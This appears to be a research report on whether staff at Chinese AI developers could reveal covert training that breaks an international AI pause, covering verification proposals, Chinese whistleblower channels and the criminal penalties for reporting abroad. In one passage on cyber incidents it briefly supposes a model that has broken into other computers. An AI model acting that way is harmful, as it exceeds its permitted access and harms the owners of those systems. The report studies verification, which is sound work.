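# Can staff at AI developers in China and other authoritarian states report covert training during a pause?

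## What is employee evidence of a training pause, and what does it need in order to work?

Suppose that the leading AI developers have promised to stop training models above an agreed size. Some months later, an engineer at one of them notices a job on the company's cluster labelled "evaluation". It has occupied thousands of chips for weeks and keeps saving copies of an unannounced model, because it is really a training run. Satellite images can show roughly how large the data centre is but not what its chips are computing, so outsiders may not learn of the run unless the engineer reports it.

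A *pause* is a commitment to temporarily stop AI training above an agreed limit. A *verifier* is a body or state with the right to check compliance. *Covert training* is training that breaks a pause and that those responsible hide from the verifier. *Employee evidence* is what staff tell a verifier about compliance through their statements, reports or silence. It is an open question whether such evidence could come out of China, Russia or a Gulf state, even if those governments intend to keep their word. An honest government would still have to convince outsiders, who can judge only by what they are able to learn.

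No international pause is in force, but several proposals describe one in detail. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime in which states ban training runs above a threshold of computation, monitor chips, track the production of new ones and let other states verify compliance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Each country would still have an incentive to advance secretly. Computing capacity would keep growing even if both countries honoured the pause, so a secret project would catch up with the most advanced pre-pause systems sooner. A late warning would therefore be less useful than an early one.

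Employees might reveal covert training that counting chips would miss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 20.2 million chips have been produced and traces 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) would be difficult to hide, but inspectors could not rule one out with full confidence. The paper suggests whistleblower programmes for this situation, to complement other kinds of detection.

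*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a definition of whistleblowing that requires a current or former member of an organisation to disclose information to someone who may be able to act on it. An engineer who confides in a friend therefore has not blown the whistle. A *domestic report* goes to the employer or to an authority of the employee's own state, and an *outside report* goes to a foreign government, an international body or the press. How much the two differ depends on where the engineer lives. In an *open society*, courts, the press and the law protect a person who exposes the state or a firm it backs, while in a *closed society* they do not. Every country falls somewhere between these two extremes.

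### Three ways of learning from staff

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the RAND research institute, gives the fullest account of how a verifier might use employees. It proposes six layers of verification, each meant to give some assurance on its own. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people.

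In a whistleblower programme, staff report violations through a formal channel that their employer and government have accepted. They might see some of the company's declarations in confidence, meet the verifier regularly and earn a reward for a report that proves true. In an interview, the person questioned may not want to reveal anything, so inspectors look for accounts that contradict each other, or for someone who lies badly. National intelligence covers human sources, intercepted communications and computer intrusion, and may succeed without the suspected state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues prefer national agencies to an international one for this work. National governments have spent decades building the capability, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from states.

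All three rely on the reasoning that a large group finds it hard to collude without a disclosure or a leak, and that large AI projects involve hundreds of people. As a rough measure of project size, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers had named in their own technical papers. They found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (85 of them "core" contributors), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 (222 core) and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini (712 core).

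These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024, and they are an imperfect measure of how many people could notice a violation. The companies defined "contributor" differently. The GPT-4 count leaves out Microsoft, which supplied the infrastructure, and the lists probably omit the people who built and maintained the data centres, some of whom could notice a violation. However, many people on such a list could do their jobs without knowing how large the main training run was. Automation may also shrink the workforce, a possibility Baker and colleagues raised in 2025, though they added that managers, data-centre workers and human overseers might remain. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

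Baker and colleagues judge the personnel layers to be simple, with precedents, and possible to start at short notice, but call their effectiveness "unclear". Whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie. A violator could confine the work to a few people and keep them under watch.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much permission the method needs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists whistleblowers beside satellites under "national technical means", its heading for methods that a state can use without the other side's approval. (The term more commonly covers only a state's own satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing.) That classification fits a lone engineer who decides to talk, but not a programme with regular meetings, whose most useful features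 depend on the inspected state's cooperation, as Baker and colleagues point out.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is more pessimistic. It assumes that whistleblower systems can help in relatively open domains, such as academic research in open societies, but cannot be relied on for militaries or secret government projects. This distinction depends on the kind of project as well as the country. Whistleblowers could not be relied on at a classified laboratory in the United States, for example, and might reveal more about a university group in a fairly closed country.

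### What a report has to get through

The engineer's observation can reach a verifier and serve as evidence only if all six of these conditions hold. The engineer must know about the run, recognise it as a violation, be willing to report it and be able to reach a recipient. The recipient must be independent of the violator and must believe the report.

Which people know about a covert training run depends on how the violator hides it. For a run inside a data centre that the verifier already monitors, Baker and colleagues list the researchers and engineers who work on it, the staff whose legitimate project serves as cover, the officials who ordered it, the specialists who deceive the monitoring equipment and the staff who manage the cluster. A secret data centre also involves builders, guards, suppliers and people in procurement, finance and law. The violator can limit what these people know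 through *compartmentalisation*, dividing the work so that few of them know its overall purpose. Democracies do this too. The Manhattan Project restricted where its scientists could live and travel and whom they could meet. A closed society's main advantage is that it can keep the work secret for longer, because it has fewer journalists, legislators and courts that might expose it. It could also move the run from a commercial developer to a military site, away from every employee whom the verifier expects to meet.

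To recognise a violation, an engineer who knows about a run must also know where the limit lies, what counts as training and whether the government has obtained an exemption for the job. Scher therefore includes "researcher education and outreach" in his catalogue of 28 mechanisms, which means telling researchers the rules, the penalties and how to report violations. He notes that this verifies nothing by itself but would be cheap and would strengthen whistleblowing. He also suggests that national leaders publicly declare that joining a covert project is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. A closed society could omit both measures without breaking any rule about training. If staff never see the text of the agreement and a manager tells them that the run is approved, most have no way to check.

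Staff must also be willing to report. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, looked at well-known whistleblowers, mostly American, and found that nearly all acted at least partly for moral reasons. Common deterrents were fear of retaliation, social pressure, and doubt that anyone would act on the report. AI may give staff a strong moral motive to report. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, argues that people inside a secret project may fear what they are building.

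A closed society can make it more dangerous to act on that fear. It can classify the run as a *state secret*, information that is a crime to disclose, so that reporting the run is illegal whatever it involved. Open societies also punish leaks of classified information, but a defendant there has a better chance of an independent court and sympathetic press coverage. Harack and colleagues add two quieter methods: choosing loyal staff from the start and privately threatening an employee's family. No outsider could verify that a government had refrained from either. Money might make employees more willing to report, but according to the notes to the draft treaty, rewards from other states could look like paying citizens to defect, and an engineer may see them the same way.

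An engineer who is willing to report covert training still needs a way to reach a verifier. Wasil and colleagues warned that a determined state could block employees physically or digitally from making contact. Encryption only partly solves this problem. Baker and colleagues observe that the usual tools for private communication, such as the anonymity network Tor, do not protect someone whose screen is in view of a camera or whose computer is already compromised. Going abroad to talk may be impossible for an employee who needs *travel approval*, official permission to leave, or who is under an *exit ban*, an order that forbids a named person to leave the country. Two proposed ways around these obstacles, regular visits to a building that the verifier controls and asylum for the whistleblower's family, each need a government's consent.

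Employee evidence also needs a recipient who is independent of the violator. An engineer who tells the compliance office about a training run that the chief executive ordered has informed the violator. The whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied tended to turn to more independent, external recipients as their cases went on. Reporting externally carries risk even in open societies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that legal protection tends to apply only if the law covers the subject and the employee has followed the established procedure. In a closed society, an external report may achieve nothing, since the regulator, the prosecutor and the newspaper can all answer to the same leadership.

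How much this matters depends on who is cheating. Scher distinguishes between covert state projects, established companies that generally obey the law, and rogue academics and small groups. If a company breaks a pause that its government wants to keep, a domestic report could work well even in a very closed country, because the authorities have a strong reason to act on it. They might stop the run within days. But the foreign verifier might never hear of it, so it could not credit the government with enforcing the pause. If the government itself ordered the run, a domestic report goes to the violator, and only an outside report can inform anyone else.

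Finally, the report has to be believed. Rewards may tempt people to invent allegations, and rival governments or companies have their own reasons to spread false ones. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than their chance of success, which a competent office can keep low by checking. Baker and colleagues would pay only for what others can independently confirm. The government of a closed society can prevent confirmation by refusing access to the site and keeping the whistleblower's colleagues out of reach. Another state may have intelligence that supports the report but withhold it because publishing it could expose a source. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. How strong the evidence must be depends on what the verifier wants to do. A report too weak to justify abandoning a treaty may still justify a surprise inspection, if the treaty allows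 one.

Despite these obstacles, the verifier needs only one person's report to reach it. Large numbers therefore help: if several hundred people saw something, a single engineer with unusual nerve or a cousin abroad is enough. But numbers help most when people fail to report for separate reasons, one from timidity and another from ignorance. A state that classifies the project or monitors every phone obstructs everyone at once, so adding another hundred employees does little to make a report more likely.

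### When silence counts

Most of the time a verifier will hear nothing from staff, and will have to decide how much evidence that silence provides. Harack and colleagues note that a state can show fairly easily what a particular team has been doing, but can hardly show that no other team exists. Staff silence is one of the few kinds of evidence that seem to bear on whether there is another team.

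How much an absence of staff reports proves depends on how likely a report would have been if training had continued. For example, two developers might each have produced no reports. At the first, engineers know the rules, meet inspectors regularly and talk to journalists when they are angry, and smaller breaches have come out before. The lack of reports is evidence that the pause is holding there, since a breach would probably have made somebody speak. At the second, staff have never met an inspector and need permission to travel, and no internal dispute has ever reached the press, so no reports would be expected whether or not training had stopped. Their silence is not a sign of cheating either, and treating it as suspicious would penalise people for conditions they did not choose.

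The same test applies when staff report that all is well. Scher considers asking developers for regular statements in which several employees from different divisions, such as five or more, declare that no prohibited research is under way. He says this would be easy to set up but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. A verifier can learn something from the signatures if one of the signers could have refused without losing their job or freedom.

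## Where can an employee of a Chinese AI developer report, and how close is the state to the developer?

An engineer at a Chinese AI developer who discovers covert training can report it within China. Government agencies run complaint hotlines and pay rewards to insiders, and since April 2026 AI developers have had to provide a channel for reporting ethics violations. However, these channels were not designed for reporting violations of a training limit, and all reports go to the developer or to some part of the Chinese state. Whether a domestic report would help depends on who is hiding the run: the company alone, the company together with local officials, or the central government.

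### Rewards, hotlines and petitions

China has no unified whistleblower law, according to *Managing Whistleblower Allegations in China* (2026), a guide for foreign companies by the law firm CMS. The rules differ by industry, and most of the reward schemes are recent.

The policy behind them followed a vaccine scandal. In 2018 a veteran worker at Changchun Changsheng, one of China's largest vaccine makers, tipped off the national drug regulator. Its inspectors found that the company had fabricated production records for 110,000 doses of rabies vaccine, and company executives were arrested, as Caixin's *China Mulls Whistleblower System for Food and Drug Safety* (2019) reported. The following year the State Council, China's cabinet, told ministries and provincial governments to create systems for whistleblowers and internal informants in *国务院关于加强和规范事中事后监管的指导意见* (2019), its guidelines on supervising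 businesses. The guidelines call for large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or major hidden dangers. A reckless training run might count as such a danger even if it broke no Chinese rule. But the guidelines only instruct agencies, so an engineer can't claim a reward or protection until an agency writes a scheme that covers AI.

The State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices product safety and competition, has the broadest scheme so far. Since December 2021 it has offered up to 1 million yuan (about $157,000 at the time) for reports of major violations. The main conditions, according to Clifford Chance's *Whistleblowing in China* (2022), are that the agency did not already know about the violation and that an investigation has confirmed the report and closed the case. According to CMS, major violations include serious breaches of safety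 rules for food, drugs and industrial products, violations that create regional or systemic risks, and suspected crimes that officials refer for prosecution. A secret training run fits none of the product categories. A sympathetic official could perhaps treat it as a systemic risk, but the engineer could not count on that.

The scheme also excludes anyone who took part in the wrongdoing, so an engineer who helped run the covert training might get nothing, while a technician who only noticed it could still qualify.

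The drug regulators' scheme of May 2025 is closer to what an AI engineer would need, because it targets insiders with technical knowledge. It covers current employees, people who left within the past year, suppliers and temporary contractors, but Zhong Lun's *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors* notes that they must all give their real names. The securities regulators' draft rules of September 2025 were more flexible, offering rewards to anonymous reporters who would identify themselves if the authorities asked. The final rules took effect that December. The *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Whistleblower Reward Mechanism* (2020) set out another scheme, which covers pollution.

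An engineer might be able to use one of these schemes indirectly. If a listed developer had misled investors about a secret data centre, or the site had broken environmental rules, the engineer could report that without mentioning the pause. The report could bring officials to the site, but they would not necessarily know what to look for.

Lawyers disagree about how well the law protects an employee who reports. Clifford Chance writes that an employer who retaliates may face administrative and criminal penalties, and that the employee may be entitled to reinstatement with back pay or to twice the normal severance. CMS's *Whistleblower protection and reporting channels in China* finds no protection in labour law against the dismissal of a whistleblower. A newer CMS guide does find a ban on retaliation, but the fine for ignoring an order to correct a violation is 2,000 to 20,000 yuan, a trivial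 amount for a large AI developer.

An employee can also use general complaint routes. Cities run a 12345 hotline that takes complaints about almost anything, and the petition system lets people write to or visit a government office at any level. The petition rules forbid retaliation and bar officials from passing an accusation to the person accused. But the office that receives a complaint usually refers it to the body responsible for the subject or the place, so a petition sent to Beijing about a data centre in Guizhou may well end up with officials in Guizhou.

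Cyber incidents can be reported more directly to the national government. Rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious incidents, some within an hour, and encourage individuals to report them too. Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), an interview with the cyberspace regulator, lists six ways to report, including the 12387 hotline, a website and a WeChat mini-program.

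Covert training would rarely qualify as a reportable cybersecurity incident. The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, in China Law Library's translation, define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and has adverse effects on the country, society or the economy. A training run that works as intended does no such harm. An engineer might have an incident to report if colleagues had damaged a monitoring system to hide the run, or if the model had broken into other computers. But incidents that involve state secrets follow a separate procedure, so this channel would not cover a classified project.

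### What the AI rules add

The complaint route in China's first rules for generative AI is for customers. Under the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must set up a portal for public complaints, and users may report unlawful services to the authorities. The measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exemption would cover most covert training, at least until the developer released the model.

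In April 2026, China's industry ministry and nine other agencies issued AI ethics rules. The rules cover research and development inside China that may pose ethical risks to public order, life and health, among other things, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). Before such a project begins, the person in charge must submit a plan to an ethics committee that describes the project's funding, staff, data and algorithms and assesses its risks. Article 31 tells local authorities, central government departments and the developers themselves to set up channels for reporting violations.

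Ethics review rules may give an engineer something to report even if the limit on training never becomes part of Chinese law. If the project needed a review, the people hiding it would have to skip the review or lie in it. The engineer could then complain that a large project had no ethics approval, or that its application was false. Formally, this would be an ordinary complaint under a Chinese regulation, and it need not mention a foreign agreement.

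However, Article 31 of the rules offers no reward or protection to the person who reports. The rules also do not treat the size of a training run as a reason for closer scrutiny. They require outside experts to re-examine three kinds of project: systems that merge humans with machines and strongly affect behaviour or health, systems that can influence public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety is at stake. A developer could claim that a general-purpose model was none of these. Regulators are still working out how to apply the rules. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) describes a trial that began in May in selected provinces.

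Before these rules, an unlisted private developer had no general duty to give staff a reporting channel. Companies listed in China and firms owned by the central government had to provide one, mainly to catch fraud and corruption. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary AI Safety Commitments, which Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares with the pledges that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul. The Chinese signatories promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can do and to build internal structures for security. Singer does not mention any promise to hear or protect staff who raise concerns. The law firms' guides contain no example of a Chinese AI developer that publishes a channel for safety reports. Some developers may have internal channels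 that outsiders cannot see, and Article 31 should in time lead to more of them.

An engineer who worries about catastrophic risk might prefer to approach the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), since a professor there may be easier to trust than a hotline. CnAISDA is a network of universities and research institutes, launched in February 2025, that describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its experts include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and some of them have spoken publicly about catastrophic risks.

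However, CnAISDA is poorly placed to act on a report. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it also advised the government. As of June 2025 it showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models, though several of its member institutes did test them. Singer, Elmgren and Guest could not establish its exact relationship with the government, but two of its members sit under the industry ministry. CnAISDA could pass a warning to senior officials or help a government that wanted to tell foreigners about a breach, but it has no known power to enter a data centre.

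### How close is the state to the developers?

The evidence shows that the Chinese state has a great deal of power over AI developers, but there is much less evidence about whether officials know what each one is training. If every developer were in effect part of the state, a domestic report would always reach the violator.

Chinese company law requires every company to let the Communist Party set up an organisation inside it and to support that organisation's activities. The Party committee has a formal say in major decisions at state-owned companies and a weaker official role at private ones. A committee could tell officials about covert training without going through the chief executive, but its secretary may also be a senior manager, and its members may not know what is running on the company's chips.

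The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know of it. It is reasonable to infer that a developer would find it hard to refuse an intelligence agency's request for help with a secret model, and that its staff would have a legal duty to keep quiet. The law alone is not evidence that an agency has made such a request to any particular developer.

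State shareholdings vary from company to company. In the best-known example, a state-backed entity bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in 2021 and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. Such special shares can give the state far more influence than their size suggests. But the subsidiary held licences for ByteDance's media business in China, so the board seat is weak evidence of who oversees ByteDance's AI research. The example also doesn't show that other developers have such shares.

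Registration gives the government more technical information about AI products. Companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. Inspectors can require them to explain their models and where their training data came from. But developers need not include models they have never offered to the public in these filings, so the regulator could be unaware of a covert training run.

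The industry's own initiatives also involve the state. Singer notes that an industry alliance led the work on the AI Safety Commitments under the industry ministry's guidance, and that a ministry think tank announced them. He considers the links between government and industry more explicit in China than in the West. The alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The ministry therefore has regular contact with developers and is also one of the main authorities that would receive a report under the ethics rules.

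The clearest recent display of state power concerned Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it in late December 2025 for about $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw. The order came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that it was one line long and did not name Meta. The law firm O’Melveny concluded that moving abroad does not free a company from Chinese scrutiny if its technology, founders or research have links to the mainland.

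The Manus case also affected other companies. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that Beijing had moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms. Two of Manus's founders could not leave the country during the investigation, and leading AI staff at private companies now needed approval to travel abroad. Losing American investors could matter for employee evidence, because a foreign shareholder with a board seat is one of the few outsiders who might hear about an unexplained data centre.

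The Manus case is also evidence that the state's control over technology firms is limited. The founders had moved the company and completed its sale before the government intervened, so Beijing either did not know what they were planning or did not act in time. The ride-hailing firm Didi listed its shares in New York in 2021 despite reported misgivings at the cyberspace regulator, which fined it about 8 billion yuan the following year. The government punished both companies heavily, but it would not have needed to if it had controlled them closely.

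Many of the leading developers are private companies that compete hard with one another, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent have all released rival models. A developer that expected its rivals to obey a pause would have a commercial reason to cheat, and perhaps to hide this from Beijing as well as from foreigners. Its rivals would have an equally strong reason to expose it. CMS notes that competitors in China tend to take allegations straight to the authorities, hoping for an investigation and sanctions. An engineer who had moved from the cheating developer to a rival could supply the details.

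### Who is hiding the run?

If a company is hiding a training run from a government that wants to keep the pause, a domestic report could work well, because Beijing would have good reason to act. In the vaccine case, which is a fair precedent, an insider told the national regulator something that the company had hidden from it, and the regulator inspected. The Manus order suggests that central agencies can also force an AI company to reverse something large and expensive, but that took four months, which would be slow for a training run.

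A report to the ministry would be safer than one to the company's own ethics committee, but the official who read it would need a rule to enforce and enough technical knowledge to understand the problem. The government could solve much of this by writing the training limit into Chinese law and rewarding reports of breaches. If it signed a pause and did neither, staff would have reason to doubt that it wanted their reports.

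Local officials might help the company, because a successful AI developer brings investment, tax revenue and prestige to their city or province. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries in a similar way during the national clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, when they under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials.

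Many of the reporting routes pass through these same local governments. Under the ethics rules, most developers deal with provincial departments, and only institutions that belong to the central state apply directly to central departments for expert review. Most network operators also report cyber incidents to the provincial cyberspace office. An engineer could try to bypass the province, for example by writing to the ministry in Beijing or contacting a visiting inspection team. But the ministry might ask the province to investigate, and the province would then know that someone had made a report.

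People who report officials also run a greater risk of retaliation. In 2010 the CECC, a US government commission that monitors law and human rights in China, cited figures from the Chinese newspaper *Legal Daily*. More than 70% of the official corruption cases that prosecutors had opened in the preceding years began with a tip, and 70% of the informants reportedly suffered some form of retribution. These figures are old and come from press reports, and in 2016 China adopted rules to protect and reward people who report crimes by officials. Still, the figures suggest that a report can succeed while the person who made it suffers. A domestic report might therefore stop a locally protected run, but the engineer would have good reason to hesitate, and the verifier should not rely on such reports.

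A domestic report is useless if the central government ordered the run, because every recipient inside China answers to the leadership that gave the order. The run may not even break the ethics rules, which let central departments apply special provisions in their own fields. The authorities would learn only that the employee who reported it was unwilling to keep the secret. The remaining option is to report to someone outside China, which could lead to prosecution.

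These situations can overlap. A ministry or military unit might start a project without telling the top leadership. Or a company might begin a training run in secret, and the central government might learn of it from an engineer's report, decide that the model was too valuable to give up, and let the work continue under state protection. The engineer would have followed the rules, but the report would have led the government to become responsible for the violation too.

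A foreign verifier might see no reports from staff and a government that denies knowing of any violation, whether a company or province had deceived Beijing about the training run or Beijing had ordered it. An engineer may not know who approved the run either, since a manager who claims approval "from above" could mean the chief executive, the provincial government or the central leadership.

If Beijing announced that it had caught a company breaking the pause and had stopped the training, outsiders still might not know whether the state was behind the run. A sincere government would make that announcement after receiving a domestic report, but a government whose own secret project was about to be exposed might say the same thing and let a company take the blame. The announcement might also give little detail. O'Melveny notes that the Manus order gave no explanation, and outsiders would not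 learn from a similar order who had started a training run or how officials had found out about it. Under the State Council's 2019 instructions, agencies should publish the grounds and results of their enforcement decisions, but there are exceptions for state secrets and trade secrets, and the details of a large training run could be both.

The verifier could learn more from when and how Beijing disclosed the violation. A disclosure would be harder to dismiss as a cover story if it came before any foreign government had raised the subject, and more convincing still if foreign inspectors could visit the site and speak to the people who had worked there. But even a convincing disclosure would mainly show that Beijing was enforcing the pause against companies, which it could do strictly while still having a secret project of its own.

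## What could Chinese law do to an employee who reported covert training abroad?

In China, an engineer who told a foreign verifier about covert training could face anything from a fine to life imprisonment, or in extreme cases a death sentence. The charge would depend largely on who received the message and on whether officials regarded the training as a state secret, which they can decide after the message is sent.

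Suppose a Chinese citizen works in China as an engineer for a private developer. The engineer writes to a foreign verifier that a training run above the agreed limit has been under way at a named data centre since March. The message contains no code, model weights or documents. Nobody asked for it, and the engineer wants no money.

The main penalties come from the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) and the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), both passed by China's legislature, the National People's Congress.

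| Provision | Conduct | Basic penalty | Other ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Law, Article 110 | Joining an espionage organisation or accepting a task from it | 10 years to life | 3 to 10 years in minor cases |
| Criminal Law, Article 111 | Illegally providing state secrets or intelligence to anyone overseas | 5 to 10 years | Up to 5 years in minor cases; 10 years to life in especially serious ones |
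| Criminal Law, Article 219-1 | Illegally providing trade secrets to anyone overseas | Up to 5 years, or only a fine | 5 years or more in serious cases |
| Criminal Law, Article 219 | Disclosing trade secrets in breach of confidentiality, in serious circumstances | Up to 3 years, or only a fine | 3 to 10 years in especially serious cases |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 54 | Espionage too minor to be a crime | A warning, a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, or up to 15 days' detention | Larger fines if the person gained 50,000 yuan or more |

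Courts may impose the death penalty under Articles 110 and 111 if the harm to the state and the people is extremely serious. They may also confiscate the offender's property.

### Is the training run a state secret?

China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024 but kept the broad original definition of a state secret (Ross, *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, 2024). The law defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that officials have classified by a legal procedure, and that only certain people may know for a certain time (NPC Observer, *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024). It lists seven categories, including science and technology, diplomacy, the economy, and a final category for anything else the national secrecy administration designates. A large training run could easily fit one of these, so the main question is whether officials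 have classified it.

If the central government ordered the run, it has probably classified information about it. Central and provincial bodies can classify information as top secret, highly secret or secret, and city governments can use the lower two levels. The head of each body, or someone the head has appointed, makes the decision. These bodies can also authorise a company that does secret work for them to classify particular matters.

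A company that is hiding a run from Beijing would not normally have this power. The secrecy administration's classification rules, in force since May 2025, also forbid officials from classifying trade secrets as state secrets. A ministry statement reported by Global Times likewise said that the seven categories do not include business secrets. On paper, then, a purely commercial run is a trade secret, and a run that the state ordered is likely to be a state secret.

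The engineer may not be able to tell how the information is classified. Officials classify information using lists that the secrecy administration draws up, usually with the ministry responsible for the field. Under the list for surveying and mapping, for example, information is secret if disclosing it would damage the field's core technology. A similar list for AI could cover almost any frontier model. The authorities have to show a list only to the people concerned, and the list itself may be secret.

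Officials can also decide after a leak whether the disclosed matter is a state secret. Under the law, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides this, and the level of secrecy, when investigators need to know. Strictly, it should determine whether the matter was already secret when the engineer sent the message. But the administration also supervises classification, so it would be ruling on a system it oversees.

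Under the 2025 rules, an official who classifies information must make a written record of who approved the decision and on what basis, and must normally mark the document or equipment. If there was no record or mark, the engineer could argue in their defense that the run was not a state secret at the time.

Chinese courts can convict someone of supplying state secrets even if the material was not marked as secret. Under the Supreme People's Court's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000), which took effect in 2001, it is enough that the person knew, or should have known, that the material concerned national security and interests. An engineer who reported a training run because it broke an international agreement would find that hard to deny.

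The case of Xue Feng, an American geologist, suggests this risk is real. In 2010, after a closed trial, a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison over the sale of a database on China's oil industry to the American energy information company he had worked for. Press reports said officials had classified the database only after the sale.

The engineer can be guilty of a leak without causing any damage. Rules on investigating leaks, in force since 2018, define a leak as letting a state secret become known to someone not entitled to know it. The State Secrets Law also forbids mentioning state secrets in private communications and requires any citizen who discovers a leak to report it. A colleague the engineer confided in would therefore have a legal duty to tell the authorities.

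The 2024 revision of China's state secrets law added "work secrets". These are pieces of information that state bodies, or organisations that handle state secrets, produce or obtain in their work. They are not state secrets, but disclosing them would have some harmful effect. The law leaves the details to separate rules and sets no specific penalty.

An ordinary private developer probably has few work secrets, but one with classified government contracts might have some. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the revision was not meant to increase the risks for people doing business in China. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* finds that the revised law mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. The Criminal Law poses a greater risk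 to the engineer.

### Supplying secrets or intelligence abroad

Article 111 of the Criminal Law fits the engineer's message best. It can apply even if the engineer stole nothing, received no money and never dealt with a spy agency. Under this article, the recipient can be any organisation or person overseas, so it doesn't matter whether the verifier is a foreign government, an international body or a newspaper.

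Prosecutors need not prove that the run was a state secret, because Article 111 also covers "intelligence". The Supreme People's Court defined this as information that concerns national security and interests and either is not public or should not be public under regulations. No official has to classify it first. News that a Chinese developer was breaking an international pause would probably qualify, even if the government knew nothing about the run.

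The prison sentence still depends on classification. Under the court's interpretation, supplying one top-secret item abroad carries ten years to life, and supplying one highly secret item carries five to ten years. Supplying one item at the lowest level of classification, or one piece of unclassified intelligence, normally counts as a minor case and carries up to five years. A message about a company's unclassified training run would therefore start in the lowest range.

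The sentence can rise with the harm to national security and interests. If the employee's report led other states to impose sanctions or abandon the pause, prosecutors could cite this as harm. An accurate report might therefore bring a longer sentence if the verifier took it seriously.

An engineer who instead published the message online might be charged under Article 398, the general offence of disclosing state secrets, which the court's interpretation applies to serious cases of posting them on the internet. The maximum sentence is seven years, which could be lower than the maximum for sending the message to a foreign verifier. The engineer could not count on this, because prosecutors might argue that the post was a way of sending the information abroad.

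### When does a report become espionage?

Article 110 is harsher but narrower. It applies to someone who endangers national security by joining an espionage organisation or accepting a task from one or its agents. An unsolicited message to an international inspectorate should not meet these conditions.

Writing to a foreign intelligence service would be more dangerous. CBL Translations gives the CIA and Britain's MI6 as examples of what China regards as espionage organisations. Sending one of them an unsolicited message may not count as joining it or accepting a task. But if the service replied by asking, for example, how many chips the run was using, and the engineer agreed to find out, prosecutors could call that accepting a task. The basic penalty would be at least ten years in prison.

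This is a problem for a verifier that wants to test a report by asking follow-up questions, especially if the verifier relies on national intelligence agencies, as Baker and colleagues would prefer.

The Counter-Espionage Law defines espionage more broadly than Article 110. Since its 2023 revision, it has covered any document, data, material or article related to national security or interests, as well as state secrets and intelligence. It applies to Chinese citizens who illegally provide any of these in collusion with an overseas organisation or person, or at their instigation or with their funding, even if the recipient is not a spy agency.

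An engineer who wrote unprompted could deny having colluded with anyone. That would be harder after joining a whistleblower programme with regular meetings, or after answering a public appeal for information. A reward would make matters worse. Even if the case was too minor to be a crime, an engineer who had received a reward of 1 million yuan would be fined between 1 million and 5 million yuan.

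The law also allows state security officers, with approval from a senior officer at city level or above, to inspect phones and computers, search people suspected of espionage and freeze property. Witnesses may not refuse to give evidence. A person who knowingly provides information or technical help for someone else's espionage faces the same administrative penalties, so a colleague who confirmed the details of the run could be punished too.

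### Trade secrets, data and employment contracts

If the training run belonged only to the company, prosecutors could charge the engineer with a trade-secret offence. Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to steal or illegally buy trade secrets for an overseas organisation or person, or to illegally provide them to one. China IP Law Update notes that the recipient can be any foreign party, whereas the American law on economic espionage requires a link to a foreign government. Article 219-1 sets no maximum sentence for serious cases, but fixed prison terms for a single offence in China generally stop at 15 years.

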